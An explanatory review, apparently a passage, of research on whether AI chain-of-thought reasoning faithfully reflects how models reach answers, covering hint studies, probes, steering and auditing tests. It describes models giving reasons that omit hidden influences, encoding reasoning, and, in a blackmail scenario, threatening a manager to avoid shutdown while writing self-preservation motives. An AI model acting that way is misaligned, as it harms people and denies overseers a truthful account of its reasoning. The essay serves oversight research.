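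The most effective hint was an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it, followed by a request to explain it, much as in the choice-blindness experiments. The least effective was an answer placed in a metadata tag.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models disclosed that they had used a hint in fewer than 20% of samples. Suppose a model that used a hint fails to mention it 80% of the time, and a model that didn't use it never mentions it. The omission is then only 1.25 times as likely when the hint had no effect as when it did, so it should hardly reassure an auditor.

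### Opposite questions, same answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of opposite questions that can't both have the same correct answer.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 samples. The reason given in one chain of thought was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 samples. This time the reason given in the chain of thought was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

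The first answer is correct and its argument is sound. An auditor who had asked only that question would have had no reason to suspect that a general tendency to answer "no" might have contributed to the answer.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten samples per question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
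- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across similar questions.
- That leaning favoured the wrong answer to the question on which the model did worse.

The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had two such pairs, or 0.04%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

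Some of the flagged pairs could be flukes, since a model that guessed at random would meet the first condition about 4% of the time. But when the researchers drew many more samples from eight models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

Models often kept the same answer by changing the facts, for example by giving a different release date for the same film. Sometimes they changed the standard of comparison instead, as with the river. More reasoning didn't always help. When allowed to reason for longer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made up reasons for yes or no where it had previously declined to answer.

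A more innocent explanation is that the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then really lead to the answer. The chain of thought would be a faithful record of reasoning from badly recalled facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, because the errors follow the model's general leaning and its internal activity partly encodes that leaning before the reasoning begins. They acknowledge they haven't settled which causes which.

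### Removing a stated reason

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a scenario in which an AI system at a fictional company learns from emails that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their chains of thought sometimes include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

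To find out whether such sentences affected the decision, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. At each sentence, they had the model write a new continuation from that point 100 times, which they call resampling. They then compared what the model did after a sentence with a different meaning with what it did after the original sentence:

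importance = D(outcomes with the sentence replaced ‖ outcomes with the sentence kept)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change the probabilities.

A model may drop an idea and bring it back two sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever the idea returned. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to keep its idea out. Their improved measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

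In all four models, sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no effect on what the model did, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.003 would correspond to a shift from 50% to about 54%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the manager about the affair, mattered more.

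The stated motive therefore looks more like a rationalization than a cause. But removing the sentence leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and they could still influence the model even if its written reasoning never mentions survival. Macar and colleagues accept that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes, and they don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation.

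They also found that the effect of an edit depends on how it is made. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail. The effects were larger when the researchers had the model write many possible sentences at that point and kept one with the meaning they wanted, which in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore or correct a sentence it would never have written, so when a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

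### How a hint can steer the reasoning

Macar and colleagues then studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

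They gave the model the same question without the hint, added the first sentence of that chain of thought, and sampled 100 endings. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The share of samples that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually with each added sentence.

The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains of thought. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", which they regard as real but biased. They note that hints usually don't change a model's answer, which would be surprising if models simply adopted the hinted answer and defended it.

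If they are right, the text helped produce the answer, because it still made the model more likely to give that answer after the hint was removed. But the text may be selective, like the art dealer's list of suspicious features, so an auditor could check every sentence and find none false. Likewise, the twenty chains of thought about the painting could all contain real reasoning and still share an error if the buyer's email had influenced every one.

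Ordinary details can also influence a model's answer. Macar and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model assess job applications and changed only the name on each CV, using names stereotypical of Black women and White men. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, but differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision to offer an interview.

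### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked for settled answers inside the model. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it began to reason. They then averaged the activity for questions that it went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

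w = average for yes − average for no

The more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction of w, the more strongly it predicts a yes. Researchers call this predictor a probe and often score it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

The table shows the average gain in accuracy from reasoning, then the range across the five models for the other measures. For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version containing a mistake.

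| Task | Gain from reasoning | Probe's AUC | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by mistaken reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 0 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Spotting anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging sports claims | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

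On the two tasks where reasoning barely improved average accuracy, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. The reasoning could still have produced those answers, because some conclusions are easy to predict. One question described a man speaking into his iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima, and anyone who notices the phone can predict what a careful reasoner will conclude. The ellipsis test is more direct, and it rarely changed the answer. With only two options, a model that could only guess without its reasoning would have changed its answer about half the time. Gemma 2 9B was the only model that changed its answers that often, and it did so only on the sports task.

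A model can settle on an answer before it reasons and still change it in response to an argument. In every model, mistaken reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers about anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed any reasoning to give those answers.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction w could influence the answer. They steered the model by adding a multiple of w to its activity while it was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one example, the model had correctly judged it implausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. After steering, it judged the claim plausible and wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated only true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

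These examples look a lot like confabulation, but they don't show how often models confabulate without steering. In a sample of 200 chains of thought in which steering had produced a wrong answer, 108 contained false premises and failed to support their conclusion, so strong steering may have damaged the reasoning in general. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have influenced the answer directly.

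Probes predicted the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, considerably less well than those of the five smaller models on every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect on it compared with a push in an unrelated direction. Such models may work out more of their answers while writing, so we shouldn't assume that they settle answers in advance as often as the smaller models seem to.

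### Detecting the influence of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect motivated responses in their hint experiment. They used Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, with four sets of questions covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. They kept the test questions out of the probes' training data and used keywords to exclude chains of thought that mentioned an expert's hint or a metadata tag.

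Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes distinguished responses that would be motivated from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and an auditor flags every response that scores above the midpoint between the two averages, a motivated response is about 1.5 to 2.9 times as likely to be flagged as any other response. A flag is therefore useful for choosing which responses to examine, but too weak to settle any single case.

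The researchers also compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought and judged whether the hint had caused the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano did, and a probe applied afterwards did better. A stronger model in place of GPT-5 nano might have narrowed the gap.

A separate test measured whether a probe could identify the option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell midway through to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But probes at the end of the reasoning could also identify the hinted option when the model hadn't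 followed the hint, so detecting that option doesn't show that the model used the hint.

It also isn't clear what the earlier probes detect. A hint is most likely to change the answer to a question that the model can't answer well alone, so a probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a settled answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether their probes would work on subtler influences than a planted hint. (They call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", but Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found that models didn't reproduce the human pattern in four replicated studies.)

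### Whether settled answers produce less varied reasons

Variety in a model's arguments would be a sign of real reasoning if models that defend a settled answer kept repeating the same argument. In a comparison relevant to this, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led to those answers. This is one way to produce training material for other models.

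For each question, they sampled five chains of thought written with the answer in view and five written without it. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the texts in each group:

diversity ratio = variety with the answer given / variety without it

A ratio below 1 would mean that seeing the answer made the reasoning less varied. The reported ratio was 166.3, with an interval from 10.6 to 459.5. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the ratio was 169.9.

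Reasoning towards a given answer was on average about 166 times as varied as ordinary reasoning, but a few questions may account for most of that figure. On those questions, the five ordinary chains of thought were almost identical, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. An average of about 166 could come from 99 questions with a ratio of 1 and a single question with a ratio of 16,500. Peng and colleagues treat the ratio only as a "stress diagnostic", and a median would have been more informative. The result doesn't support the idea that settled answers produce less varied reasons, but it also doesn't show that they produce more varied reasons on a typical question. Giving a model the answer may also have different effects from letting it settle on one itself.

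An auditor who looks for signs of the answer in the wording can also be misled. Peng and colleagues measured how much easier the model's next word was to predict when the answer was visible, since a large difference suggests that the answer is guiding the text. Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised this measure from 47.5 to 52.5 on a 100-point scale. On a second model, the measure rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, so the effect may be small.

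### Removing, rewording or replacing the reasoning

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests that need little compute. Each changes the chain of thought and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. The necessity test removes the reasoning. The paraphrasability test rewords it, which should lower the probability only slightly unless the exact wording encodes hidden information. The substantivity test replaces it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem, to check whether the content matters or only the extra time to compute.

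If p is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and p₀ is its probability without it, then

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

A necessity score near 0 means the model could have given the answer without the reasoning, and a score near 1 is supposed to mean it needed the reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 90%, the score is 0.96. But if it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, the score is still 0.83, although the model hardly needed the reasoning. An auditor should look at the two probabilities as well as the score.

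To check the tests, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to have particular faults. One wrote post-hoc reasoning, one encoded its reasoning, and one wrote about an unrelated problem while still giving the right answer. They used three kinds of puzzle on which a similar model scored below 20% without reasoning and above 90% with it. Each test detected its intended fault, although the sign of encoded reasoning sometimes faded as training continued.

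The post-hoc case was easy to detect because the prompt told the model the correct answer. The necessity test removed the reasoning but left that answer in the prompt, so the model could repeat it. This shows that the test works when the answer is plainly available, but not that it would detect an answer settled by a subtle bias. The test could also make reasoning look more necessary than it is, since a model trained always to reason may do badly without reasoning just because the situation is unfamiliar.

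### When a settled answer is still a good one

An answer settled before the reasoning begins can still be correct. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with a well-founded answer would waste effort by working it out again. If the model makes a mistake while reasoning, returning to its first answer may be better than continuing from the mistake. Someone who knows how often a model's immediate answers are right can use that record to decide how far to trust them, whatever reasons come with them.

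Easy questions also need no reasoning. One of the questions about social behaviour was whether it is appropriate to keep things clean, and there is nothing wrong with a model answering yes both with and without reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model's initial belief was strong, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor measure of unfaithfulness, and removing the reasoning is more informative on problems that the model can't solve without it.

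Another objection is that hint experiments demand too much of an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Nudged reasoning gives this view some support, since the written steps may help produce the answer even if they omit what influenced the choice of steps. Such an account is incomplete rather than false. An auditor can still use it to find a mistaken step, but not to rule out influences it doesn't mention.

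### What the auditor should do next

Suppose the twenty chains of thought had a 90% chance of being this varied if the evidence about the painting produced the answer, and an 80% chance if the buyer's email did. The variety then favors the evidence by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Nobody has measured these rates, but nothing in the existing experiments suggests that they are far apart. The auditor can still check each reason separately, as with the dealer's complaints.

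To learn where the answer came from, the auditor has to change something and sample again. Suppose the auditor deletes the email. If the share of samples with the answer "forgery" falls from 100% to 55%, the email had a large effect. If it stays at 100%, the email wasn't needed, but something else in the file could still have settled the answer. The auditor can also ask whether the painting is genuine, to check whether the model tends to answer yes to any question about it.

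Changing the evidence doesn't require guessing what might have biased the model. The auditor could leave the email in place and replace the pigment report with one that found only old pigment. Suppose the share of "forgery" answers would fall clearly in 80% of such tests if the model relied on the evidence, but in only 10% if its answer was already settled. A clear fall would then be 8 times as likely if the model relied on the evidence, and the absence of one would be 4.5 times as likely if the answer was already settled.

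Changing only the pigment report may not be enough, because the brushwork and canvas might justify the same answer on their own. The auditor should therefore also test a version of the file in which every feature the model cited is consistent with a genuine painting. If the answer is still "forgery" in all twenty samples, but with new reasons, the original reasons weren't necessary for that answer.
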